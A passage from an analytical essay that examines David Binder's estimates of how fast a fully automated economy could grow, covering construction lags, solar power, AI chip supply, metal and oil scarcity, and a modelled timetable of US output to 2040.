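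Binder's economy gets some of the remaining speed by concentrating on goods that help make more goods, so it doesn't need to build things like shopping centres. It gets more of it by running its equipment harder.

The table therefore shows how fast industry could expand if its owners wanted expansion above everything else. It isn't a forecast for an automated country whose people consume most of what it produces.

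### Do other countries give the same answer?

Binder repeats the calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, assuming that labour is free and equipment is used as much as it is today. The available tables divide each economy into only 45 sectors.

Two results are clearly unreliable. Ireland's growth rate of 1.14 reflects multinational companies that report profits there but own little equipment there. The British figure of 0.92 appears to come from faulty capital data. Rates in the other 16 countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which gives doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years.

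Binder calls these results comparable, which is fair if the question is whether an automated economy would double in about a year or about twenty. But the differences compound, so ten years of growth would multiply output by about 50 at the German rate and about 900 at the French rate. Greece has a higher rate than both Germany and Japan, even though it isn't known for making machine tools. Differences in how countries measure capital probably explain much of this, so the estimates could easily be wrong by a quarter in either direction.

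The American rate is 0.54 in this comparison, against 0.61 in the more detailed calculation. Binder attributes the gap to the comparison's broader sectors, which average industries that need a lot of capital with those that need little. He therefore expects finer data to raise the other countries' rates as well. The 18 countries do not include China, which makes nearly all the world's humanoid robots.

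Binder also notes that his result agrees with earlier estimates, including Davidson and Hadshar's, but the overlap between their work and his makes this weaker confirmation. Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt are thanked in the Forethought note for suggesting its factory estimate, and Arnscheidt did early work on Binder's project. Both calculations also use capital data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

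### Frozen recipes and old data

An input-output table lists how much of each input an industry uses to make its product. The calculation assumes that these amounts stay fixed, so every future car will take as much steel as a car takes today. It also assumes that factories can't switch to another material when steel becomes scarce and never find a better method.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that using fixed recipes makes his estimate cautious. He calls them "too conservative" because firms chose them when prices were very different. A company that pays $30 an hour for labour may leave an expensive machine idle at night to avoid paying another shift. If robot labour were nearly free, the company would add robots wherever they could increase the machine's output.

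Some of the recipes are wasteful in other ways. For example, Binder's running costs for automated data centres still include advertising, because he took the figures from existing data-processing companies. Removing such expenses would probably raise the growth rate slightly.

But using fixed recipes can also make estimates too optimistic. It means assuming that new mines will be as good as existing ones, which is an error Binder corrects for separately. And no official recipe exists for a mass-produced robot that can replace a worker, so Binder builds one by combining 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. He also assumes that making robots takes the same kind of plant as making cars. This is a sensible guess, but it could miss the cost of precise parts such as gears and hands. The tenfold-cost case allows for a large error.

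The age of the data is a smaller problem. The US Census Bureau collects the information every five years, and the detailed tables take so long to compile that the latest ones describe 2017 and will be 13 years old by 2030. Binder considers using old data conservative too, since production methods improve. This argument is stronger for solar panels and electronics than for construction, which makes up nearly a fifth of his fast-growing economy.

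Leontief's successful steel forecast is encouraging, but it was made only five years ahead, for an economy that still had human workers and used much the same methods. It doesn't show that the recipes would still hold after output had grown a hundredfold.

### Can dollars stand in for tonnes?

The tables record spending in dollars rather than physical quantities, such as the tonnes of ore and kilowatt-hours of electricity that steelworks need. Binder argues that the industries are divided finely enough for the dollar amounts to follow the physical quantities closely.

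High or low prices don't by themselves cause an error. Suppose that in the two-product economy a machine costs $1,000 and a unit of electricity costs $100. Making $1,000 worth of machines a year then takes $500 of capital and $25 of electricity, and each dollar of electricity takes $20 of capital. The growth rate without depreciation is 1 / (0.5 + 0.025 × 20), which is still 1. Any other pair of prices would give the same result, as long as all buyers paid the same price for the same product.

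Grouping different products into one category causes errors. Suppose an electronics sector makes equal values of headphones and chips. Headphone factories need $0.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and chip factories need $2, so the average is $1.25. If an automated economy needs only chips, the average understates the capital required by more than a third.

This problem is worse for equipment than for materials. Binder has purchase data for 398 industries but capital data for only about 70 broader ones, so he assigns each detailed industry the capital needs of its broader group. A factory that makes an expensive, slow-to-produce part can therefore appear to have the same capital needs as simpler factories in the same group.

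The official figures may also understate the capital needed for expansion, because they record what equipment is worth after depreciation. A ten-year-old lathe might be worth only $20,000 and still cut as many parts as a new one that costs $50,000, but an expanding economy would have to build new ones. If gaps like this meant that new capacity needed twice as much capital as the figures suggest, the growth rate at current equipment use would fall from 0.56 to about 0.3. It would fall slightly less if the equipment also lasted longer than the statistics assume.

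Binder points out that much recorded depreciation reflects equipment going out of date rather than wearing out, so a world with fixed technology would have less to replace, which would help growth. But the same fact means that many old machines work better than their recorded value suggests, which makes the $50,000 lathe a more serious concern.

### Scarce parts and missing robots

Commenting as djbinder, Binder accepts that his calculation could miss a shortage of chips because they are grouped into a larger sector. He doubts that chips would hold back an economy that already had the right mix of industries, since chips make up a small share of its capital. If chip factories took longer to build, the economy could start more of them in advance.

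That answer works for steady growth, where every industry is already large enough to supply the others, but it doesn't help much at the start. For example, a table that groups gears with other machinery doesn't show the limited supply of planetary reducers. Binder makes the same distinction. His growth rate shows what today's technology could do in an economy designed to grow fast, but gives little indication of how soon the existing economy could reach that rate.

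Binder's calculation also assumes that the research is finished, so AI systems and robots can already do every necessary job, and that machine workers need about as much computation as a human brain. Plausible estimates of the brain's computation span four orders of magnitude, so the true figure could be about a hundred times the central one. Replacing each worker would then require about $330,000 of data centre capacity, or nearly five years of a $70,000 wage. At a thousand times the central figure, the cost would be $3.3 million.

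Binder agrees that a thousandfold higher cost could greatly slow growth, but he expects the problem to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling. This is plausible for a superintelligent system that can improve its own software. But if the delay lasted three years, the economy would lose about three doublings by 2040.

The calculation scales every industry in proportion, so a small automated sector could grow as fast as a large one if it included every essential industry or bought the missing goods from the rest of the economy. A group of automated mines, steelworks and machine factories could therefore start compounding while people still did most of the world's work.

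Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder in the podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the broader criticism that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

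Binder's argument goes too far. Growth could stay slow even with full automation if people consumed most of what the machines produced.

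## Construction time, electricity, chips and minerals

Binder's automated economy grows at 0.79 a year when factories run around the clock. The calculation assumes that new machines start work as soon as they are made, that mines stay as rich as they were in 2017, and that power stations keep burning coal and gas however large the economy becomes. Dropping these assumptions slows growth, slightly in some cases and by almost half in others.

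### How waiting slows growth

Suppose a factory takes two years to build. The first steel and concrete delivered produce nothing until it opens. In an economy growing at 3% a year, this delay hardly matters, because the economy is only 6% larger by opening day. If the economy grows at a continuously compounded rate of 80% a year, it reaches about five times its original size by then, so the factory's proportional addition to the economy is only a fifth of what it would have been at the start.

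The construction lag, L, is the time between committing materials to a project and the project starting to produce. Let a be the growth rate the economy would have with no lag. The capital that starts work today comes from materials committed L years ago, when the economy was smaller, so

dK/dt = a K(t − L)

If capital grows steadily at rate g, then dK/dt equals g K(t), and K(t − L) equals K(t) e^(−gL). Dividing both sides by K(t) gives

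g = a e^(−gL)

Because g appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. If a is 0.8 and the lag is half a year, guessing g = 0.59 makes the right-hand side 0.8 × e^(−0.295), or about 0.60, which is close enough.

| Construction lag | Growth rate g | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.9 years | 3,000 times |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 380 times |
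| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 130 times |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 years | 43 times |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 11 times |

Even with a five-year lag, growth is several times faster than today's. But a six-month lag is enough to make the economy about eight times smaller after a decade than it would be with no lag.

Long lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. Doubling *a* doubles the growth rate *g* when there is no lag, but with a two-year lag, doubling *a* from 0.8 to 1.6 raises *g* only from 0.38 to 0.54.

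The lag is shorter than the construction time because materials arrive gradually. In a one-year project, the foundations are laid about a year before they become useful, but the last machines are installed only days before. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder therefore takes the average lag to be about half the construction time.

Binder also gives buildings and equipment separate lags, since each makes up about half of the capital in a fast-growing economy. A two-year lag for buildings alone reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.49. The simple equation gives 0.38 because it delays equipment too. When both lags are six months, Binder's model gives 0.58, close to the simple equation's result. He later repeated the calculation with a different lag for each industry, and growth changed only from 0.63 to 0.68.

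Most factories take one to two years to build, which means average lags of six months to a year. Standard machines arrive within weeks of an order, but some specialised ones take over a year. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could put up a factory in three to six months. This seems plausible for an ordinary assembly plant, since human crews built Tesla's Shanghai plant in 168 days. It is less likely for a steelworks or chemical plant, where concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure and operators have to bring the process up to temperature slowly.

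### Queues and permits

A product can have a long delivery time even if it is quick to make. A factory needs about three months to make a large power transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity so it can travel between power stations and customers. But buyers wait years because earlier orders fill the factory's schedule.

Binder leaves queues like this out of his lags. That is correct for an economy already growing at a steady rate, because a transformer nobody has started building doesn't tie up any steel. Building another transformer factory would shorten the queue.

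But in the early 2030s the queue for transformers would matter a great deal. The supply in 2031 depends on how many transformers factories can make that year. If a superintelligent system designed a perfect transformer factory in 2031, it would still have to wait for the factory's machines. A company in a hurry could pay other buyers for their places in the queue, but that wouldn't produce any more transformers.

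Waiting for permits doesn't tie up much material either. If a company applies for the next ten sites while it builds the first, the waiting periods overlap and growth barely slows. But the first round of permits delays everything that follows. If an economy doubles every 1.2 years, starting two years late cuts its 2040 output to about a third of what it would have been. How quickly governments would issue permits depends on politics.

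### How long new power takes to arrive

Solar farms are among the quickest power stations to build. Factories supply the panels ready-made, and a crew can finish a large farm in about a year. Connecting the farm to the grid often takes much longer. In the United States, the developer of a typical power project completed in 2023 had applied for a grid connection about five years earlier.

New gas power stations have to wait for turbines, because turbine manufacturers, like transformer manufacturers, have years of orders to fill. Nuclear power is the slowest to build. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about ten years each, though Japanese companies finished some reactors in about four years in the 1990s.

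These delays have different remedies. A factory or data centre can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection if it is built next to its own solar farm. More turbine factories would shorten the wait for gas plants. Reactors would need a standard design that crews could build many times. Even a four-year reactor project has an average lag of two years.

The world could generate enough electricity for the robots and AI themselves. Binder assumes that a working robot draws about 1 kilowatt. At that rate, 100 million robots working nonstop would use 876 TWh a year, just over 2% of the roughly 38,000 TWh the world is likely to generate in 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that AI data centres will reach about 370 gigawatts (GW) by 2031. Running at full power all year, they would use 3,200 TWh, or 8% to 9% of the 2030 total. Most of the electricity would go to the additional smelters,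 mines and factories that an expanding economy needs.

### What solar power does to the growth rate

A gas power station is fairly cheap to build, and its owner buys fuel as needed. A solar farm needs no fuel, but almost all its cost comes before it produces any electricity. Fast growth makes that upfront investment expensive, because its materials could have gone into machines that make more machines.

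*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the effect by replacing the whole grid with one technology at a time. The estimates below use costs projected for 2030, assume round-the-clock production, and leave out construction lags.

| Source of power | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
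| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

At 2023 costs, the figure for solar with batteries is 0.37. The nuclear figure is too favorable, because reactors have the longest lags in the table.

In a later calculation, Binder also removes offices, canteens and other things that factories need only because people work there. The growth rate with today's energy sources then rises to 1.15 a year. When he replaces fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar technology, the rate falls to 0.48, and the doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 17.

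The reason is the energy payback time, the time an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. For the solar-powered grid this is about 1.6 years, including the energy used by suppliers. If the economy used all its electricity to build more solar farms, it could add at most 1/1.6, or about 64%, of its existing capacity each year. Other industries need electricity too, so the whole economy grows more slowly than that.

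Binder finds that even free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to 1.5, because the economy would still have to copy its steelworks and machine tools.

Binder acknowledges that four hours of battery storage can't power a factory through the night. In his figures, adding four hours lowers growth from 0.68 to 0.45 a year. If each further four hours needed as much extra capital, twelve hours of storage would lower growth to roughly 0.27, a doubling time of 2.6 years. A real grid would need less storage because it would also have wind, nuclear and some gas. Smelters could avoid needing storage by running only during the day, but they would then stand idle half the time, and the automated economy grows so fast partly because its equipment runs around the clock.

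### How many workers could today's chips replace?

Robots and automated office jobs need computing power. Analysts usually count AI chips in units of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A more recent Epoch article, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, puts it at around 20 million.

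Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion calculations a second, or about 2 × 10^15. Twenty million H100s can do about 4 × 10^22. The central estimate used earlier, from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, is 10^15 calculations a second per brain. At that rate, the world's AI chips could run the equivalent of 40 million brains continuously. Since people work less than a quarter of the hours in a year, the same chips could replace about 170 million full-time workers.

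Binder's figures give a higher total. In his model, an eight-chip server does 30 × 10^15 calculations a second and replaces 130 workers, so 20 million chips would replace 325 million workers. But at Epoch's rating, eight H100s do only 16 × 10^15. Binder probably used the doubled speed that Nvidia also advertises, which applies to calculations in which half the numbers are zero. At Epoch's rating, a server replaces about 70 workers, and replacing each one takes about $6,000 of data centre instead of $3,300. That is still far less than a year's wages, so the correction barely affects Binder's growth rate.

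The uncertainty about the brain matters much more, at roughly a factor of a hundred in either direction. The last column of the table assumes that computing grows 12-fold by 2031, roughly in line with Europe 2031's forecast for data centre power, and that chips do not become more efficient.

| Calculations per second to match a brain | Workers replaced by 20 million H100s | Workers replaced in 2031 |
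|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 17 billion | 200 billion |
| 10^15 | 170 million | 2 billion |
| 10^17 | 1.7 million | 20 million |

The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers. On the central estimate of the computing needed to do one worker's job, today's chips could do the work of about 5% of them, and the chips of 2031 just over half. On the highest estimate, the chips of 2031 could do the work of only about 20 million people, fewer than 1% of workers, and a shortage of computing would hold back everything else.

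The power forecast is uncertain. Europe 2031 starts from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, while The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chips Epoch counted need just over 10 GW. The two figures probably cover different equipment, so the table uses only the forecast's growth.

The central row may also be too high because chips often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when an AI system is answering questions or controlling a robot. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* therefore uses memory speed rather than calculation speed to estimate how many AI researchers a given number of chips could run. Not every chip would be available for new work, either. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less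 than half. Other companies were already using much of the rest.

But Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025. AI 2027 forecast 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which the world would reach if the total kept growing nearly as fast as in 2025.

That would be more than enough for the robots. The faster robot scenario described earlier has 130 million humanoids by the end of 2035. If each robot needs 10^15 calculations a second, together they would need about 66 million H100s. So if the central estimate is roughly right, a shortage of gears would limit robot production long before a shortage of chips did.

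### Could chip production keep up?

Chip factories take longer to build than car plants. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Each silicon wafer then takes about three months to process. The most advanced factories also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short wavelengths of light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

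*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that these machines would limit growth even if AI could do any engineer's job. Each costs about $300 million, weighs 180 tons and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. The essay says in one passage that ASML ships about 65 a quarter, but 65 a year is more believable, because the quarterly rate would add more than a thousand machines in four years, and Europe 2031 assumes a world total of about 700 by 2031.

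The same essay points out that thousands of production steps interact in ways engineers don't fully understand. To find out why 30% of the chips on a wafer fail, a factory has to process more wafers and test them. Superintelligence could learn more from each wafer, but it couldn't shorten a three-month process to a week.

Other shortages, including that of high-bandwidth memory (the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside an AI processor), currently limit AI computing more than EUV machines do. Europe 2031 calculates that 700 EUV machines could in theory produce chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI computing from 2026 onwards, more than twice what it expects to exist by 2031. According to Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, which summarises the views of the chip analyst Dylan Patel, Nvidia has secured most of the supply of both high-bandwidth memory and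 the most advanced processors, leaving Google and Amazon short. Patel expects EUV machines to become the limit in the longer run. New memory factories could ease the memory shortage within a few years, but ASML's EUV machines depend on a chain of specialised suppliers that would all have to expand together.

A shortage of skilled people could also limit chip production. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt's *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* concludes that this shortage will probably keep the world's chips from providing more than 10^36 calculations in total by 2034. That limit is extremely high. Today's 20 million H100s would need about 800,000 years to do that many calculations, and even if the stock tripled every year until 2034, it would do only about 1% of them by then. Superintelligence would also ease the shortage, since skilled engineering is the first thing it would supply.

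One commenter on the first part of Binder's series had expected the most advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and thought that doubling their production every year with today's technology could be difficult. Binder replied with the argument described above, that the economy could start building extra chip factories early. The commenter answered that this depends on whether enormous spending can speed up such a complicated industry, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling if not the first, but still thought they were unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Another commenter asked whether the problem applied only to the most advanced chips, since older kinds don't need EUV machines and would be much easier to make in larger numbers.

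The commenter is probably right about the hardware, because nobody can buy 500 EUV machines in a year when ASML makes 65. But better software could make up for slow chip production. If the stock of chips doubled only every two years, but software improvements halved the computing needed per job each year, in line with Forethought's estimate, the number of AI workers would still grow 2.8-fold a year, faster than the economy in Binder's scenario. Chips would become a serious limit if software stopped improving, or if replacing a worker took a hundred times more computing than expected.

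### Metals

Mining companies generally dig the richest deposits first, so the ore they mine gets poorer over time. Halving the share of metal in the ore roughly doubles the rock they have to move for each tonne of metal, which takes more trucks, crushers and power.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how the capital needed to produce a tonne of each metal would change if the economy grew but used metals in the same proportions as today.

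| Metal | Economy twice as large | 5 times as large | 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Higher mining costs have little effect on growth because mining is a small part of the supply chain for new capital. If mining copper and similar metals took two to three times as much capital per tonne, and mining iron took one and a half times as much, the growth rate would fall by about 0.02. A 20-fold increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc together would lower it from 0.79 to 0.75.

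Copper is the most worrying of the widely used metals. Mined ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and now averages 0.5%. That average would fall to about 0.37% if the economy doubled and to 0.15% if it grew tenfold. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and the energy needed to extract them is an estimated 100 to 1,000 times higher.

Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. An economy ten times as large that used copper in the same way would need 8 billion tonnes. Geologists estimate the total on land at 5 to 6 billion tonnes, including undiscovered deposits. Manufacturers would therefore have to replace at least a quarter of the copper with other materials.

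Aluminium is the obvious substitute for copper. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium motors are about 30% larger than copper ones. The main drawback is the electricity needed to make aluminium, around 15 megawatt-hours a tonne. Making enough to replace all the copper now in use would take about 6,000 TWh, roughly a fifth of what the world generates in a year.

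Dysprosium is scarcer and harder to replace. It helps the strong magnets in electric motors withstand heat, and robots need many such motors. Miners find it mixed with other rare earth metals. To meet five to ten times today's demand for magnets, they might have to extract 50 to 100 tonnes of unwanted metals for every tonne of dysprosium. Magnets without rare earths exist, but the common type stores only a tenth as much energy.

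Slow mine expansion could limit growth even if there is enough metal in the ground. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and doubling the amount in use within one year would take 35 times that. A new mine commonly takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production, though exploration, finance and permits account for much of that time. But the automated sector could start small. At 1% of the size of today's capital stock, it would need about 8 million tonnes of copper, or four months of current production.

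The table also covers only the start of an industrial explosion. An economy growing at 0.59 a year is ten times larger after four years. Binder expects AI to have completely changed production methods by then. This is likely, but unlike the table, it isn't calculated from today's technology.

### Oil, gas and coal

Oil would run short much sooner than any important metal. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that roughly 500 billion barrels went into making the buildings and machines that exist today.

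Binder writes in his main text that a fourfold expansion of the capital stock would largely exhaust the oil, but his appendix puts the limit at about twofold. The two figures appear to include different uses of oil. Growing fourfold means adding three times the existing capital, which takes 3 × 500 = 1,500 billion barrels, exactly what remains. But the economy would also burn oil in trucks, ships and chemical plants during the expansion. Binder estimates that one doubling would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels in total. At that rate, the oil would run out when the capital stock was 2.5 to 3 times its present size, and oil would become expensive well before then.

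Natural gas would last longer, since the world has used only 16% of it. Supplies would become tight once the economy reached eight to ten times its present size. There is enough coal for far more growth than that, and chemical companies already know how to turn it into liquid fuel, but burning that much coal would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

Scarcity of oil and gas would slow growth before they ran out. If they needed five times as much capital to extract, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. If they needed ten times as much, it would fall to 0.41, which is lower than the rate for solar power with batteries at 2030 costs. An economy that kept expanding would therefore eventually switch to electricity, even if its owners did not care about the climate.

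In his summary, Binder allows for this switch, and for poorer ores, by doubling the capital that mining and fossil fuels require. He then adds average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The result is growth of 0.59 a year with round-the-clock production, or 0.95 if machines never stop. These figures look too high for an economy that no longer uses fossil fuels. His estimate for solar power with four hours of batteries is 0.45 before any lag, and the same lags reduce it to about 0.40. Output would then double every 1.7 years and grow about 55-fold in a decade, compared with 365-fold at 0.59. In his August article, Binder also says an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

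## From today's economy to an automated one: a timetable to 2040

An economy that doubles every year or two needs many machines and a lot of metal, and today's rich economies produce little of either. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an American economy growing at its maximum rate would need far more machinery and raw metal. It would also need fabricated metal products, such as pipes and steel frames, to rise from 1.0% to 6.4% of output, and electronics from 1.1% to 6.4%.

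Most of the rest of the economy serves consumers, and the equipment in restaurants and hair salons can't make machines. So even if machines could do every job tomorrow, the few factories that make machines would first have to equip many more factories like themselves.

### Seeding an automated sector

Binder's simplest model of the transition leaves the existing economy as it is. Each year investors take a fixed share of GDP and spend it on a separate automated sector, where robots staff every mine, factory and power station. This sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows according to

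dK/dt = gK + sY

where g is the maximum growth rate, s is the share of GDP that investors put in, and Y is the GDP of the existing economy, which stays constant. If the sector starts from nothing, then after t years

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes κ dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, this happens when K equals κY, after

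T = (1/g) ln(1 + gκ/s)

years. Private investment is about 18% of American GDP, and about 13% goes to physical things such as buildings and equipment, so Binder treats 13% as a rough upper limit for s. At that share the economy doubles in about five years. At 0.1%, or roughly $30 billion a year, it still doubles in about twelve. (With g at 0.6 and κ at 3, for example, the formula gives 4.5 and 12.5 years.)

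Cutting the investment by more than 99% therefore delays the doubling by only seven or eight years. Outside money matters mostly at the start, and after that the sector generates nearly all its own capital.

The model understates how hard it would be to start. In it, the automated sector grows at its maximum rate from the first day, with every kind of plant in the right proportion. But $30 billion would buy only a few large factories, which would still need steel, chips and electricity from outside. Investors with 13% of GDP to spend would struggle to put it all into machines, because the country makes far less machinery than that, and much of the 13% is housing.

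### What the detailed model adds

To deal with this, Binder built a second model that divides the American economy into 71 sectors, using the 2017 input-output tables. An imaginary planner decides how much of its capacity each sector uses at any moment and how much new capacity to build. The planner can leave a factory idle if its products aren't worth the materials. But no sector can produce more than its equipment allows, and the planner can build new machines and buildings only from the output left after running costs, repairs and consumption.

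In the basic version, consumption and net exports stay at today's levels. Production methods also stay the same, except that robots and AI replace the workers.

The planner's eventual goal hardly affects what to build first. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in 2045 would do best to build machine tools and power stations first and switch to shoe factories near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by making a detour to reach a motorway.

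Sectors grow at very different speeds during the transition. Machinery and metal production double within months because current output is so small that moderate investment has a large effect. Construction takes longer. Electricity is the slowest of the important sectors because it is already so large that other sectors can spare little of what is needed to double it, and because each extra unit of output needs a lot of capital.

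Since every factory needs power, Binder uses the output of utilities (power, gas and water) as his best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years that output takes to grow if new capacity starts operating immediately.

| Utilities output | Free labour, equipment used as now | Robots and chips at expected cost, equipment used as now | Robots and chips at expected cost, equipment used round the clock |
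|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With round-the-clock production, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly the right mix of industries, and it is growing close to this model's maximum rate of 0.71 a year. (The 398-industry calculation gave 0.79.)

The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. This growth is similar to that in the earlier scenario based on Denain and Rivière's work, though this model can't represent a shortage of gears.

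Binder expects the first years to look like an investment boom. Investors would outbid one another for machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and factory employment might rise for a while.

Converting existing buildings and machines would help little. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but letting the planner take them apart and reuse the pieces makes electricity double at most a few months sooner, even with unrealistically little waste. Most of these assets are making things people still need, and much of the rest is housing, which can't be used to make steel. Car plants can switch to making robots, as Tesla's has, but they are a small part of the total.

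The United States could also go faster than the model allows by importing machines, if the exporting countries didn't want to keep them, but the world as a whole has nobody to import from. China makes more than half of the world's steel, so it would probably start with a more suitable mix of industries than the United States.

### Construction time and consumption

The fastest case unrealistically assumes that new power stations start operating the day their materials arrive and that consumption stays frozen while the economy booms. People who own a booming economy will want some of the benefits. With consumption frozen, investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, compared with about 40% in China.

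Binder therefore repeats the calculation with construction lags and a limit on saving. The table assumes round-the-clock production throughout.

| Highest share of output saved | Construction lag | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| No limit | 6 months | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
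| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 | More than 10 |

Limiting saving to 50% delays the first doubling by only about two months. In the early years the machine factories are expanding as fast as they physically can, and Binder finds that saving more than about 70% brings no further gain.

A six-month lag delays the first doubling by nearly two years. Six months is about right for a solar farm but much too short for a nuclear reactor.

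Real build-outs could be slower or faster than in the model. Investors might hesitate before moving their money, and the first robot crews would probably build more slowly than later ones. But companies are likely to automate a good deal before machines can do every task, in which case the economy would start with more machine factories than it had in 2017.

### What this means for 2040

Binder doesn't attach calendar years to these results. The timetable below is a separate calculation based on the case with 50% saving and a six-month lag, in which American electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and quadruples after 6.6. After that, it is assumed to double every 20 months, Binder's estimate for an automated economy that reinvests half its output.

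| Full automation becomes possible at the start of | Years of growth before 2040 | US electricity output at the start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 | About 16 times today's |
| 2033 | 7 | 4 to 5 times today's |
| 2036 | 4 | Just under double today's |

In the 2030 row, output has quadrupled by the middle of 2036. The remaining 41 months allow two more doublings, which would bring it to 16 times its starting level. The United States now generates about a seventh of the world's electricity, so 16 times its present output would be more than twice what the world generates today.

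The dates in the table are for full automation, which may come years after superintelligence. The model includes the time needed to manufacture the robots, but it starts only once a working design exists for every job. If superintelligence arrived in January 2030 and engineers then spent three years testing robot hands and learning to automate electrical installation, the 2033 row would apply. If one essential task could not be automated until 2036, the physical economy of 2040 would look much more like today's.

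The 16-fold figure is also sensitive to the other assumptions. With no lags and no limit on saving, output would be 200 to 300 times today's by 2040. With a one-year lag and saving limited to 30%, it would be less than 4 times today's, even with full automation in 2030.

The 20-month doubling time is probably too short for the later years. An economy that reinvested half its output would double about that fast at the maximum rate of 0.79, but that rate leaves out construction lags. If every doubling after the second took 2.3 years, as the second did, the figure for 2030 would be 11 instead of 16. Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth further. The solar-powered economy described earlier could grow at 0.40 a year at most, so it would take about three and a half years to double if it reinvested half its output. Switching to solar power after the second doubling would reduce the figure to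 about 8. The 2033 and 2036 rows would barely change, because those economies have little or no time left before 2040 after quadrupling.

### Who would buy the output?

Few households want 16 times as many cars, and people who have lost their jobs may not be able to afford even one. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* explains this objection with a hypothetical economy that produces only fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and still earn wages. Cheaper fish may even leave them better off.

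Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers now earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The owners want 200 fish and coconuts in total, while the machines could produce 10,000. Most of the machines stand idle, and the owners have no reason to build more.

The reasoning is sound, but the result holds only if the owners want nothing except fish and coconuts and the workers have no other income. If the government taxed the owners and gave the money to the workers, the machines would have customers again. The owners could easily afford it, because they are using only 2% of what their machines can make.

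Real owners' wants are also less limited. Jeff Bezos, for example, has put billions of dollars from his Amazon fortune into rockets, and a rocket programme can use machines just as well as a shoe shop can.

Unmet needs are also large. By Binder's estimate, physical output would have to rise more than tenfold before everyone in the world could live as well as a rich American does now. That doesn't include things few people can afford now, such as a custom-built mansion or personal care at all hours. On the timetable above, even an economy automated in 2033 would be well short of that output in 2040.

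But a need creates demand only if someone pays to meet it. A family in Malawi that wants a refrigerator adds nothing to an American factory's sales unless the family has income, cheap credit or foreign aid. A shortage of buyers is unlikely to stop the first doubling or two, because most of the new output would be machines and power stations that companies buy from one another. It could stop later doublings if a few people owned nearly everything and preferred to leave their machines idle rather than share what the machines made. Companies that expected this would also invest less from the start.

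### Would people save so much?

Americans invest about a fifth of their output, so 50% would be a large change. The usual economic tool for this question is the Ramsey model, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, which calculates how fast people would choose to let their economy grow:

chosen growth rate = (r − ρ) / η

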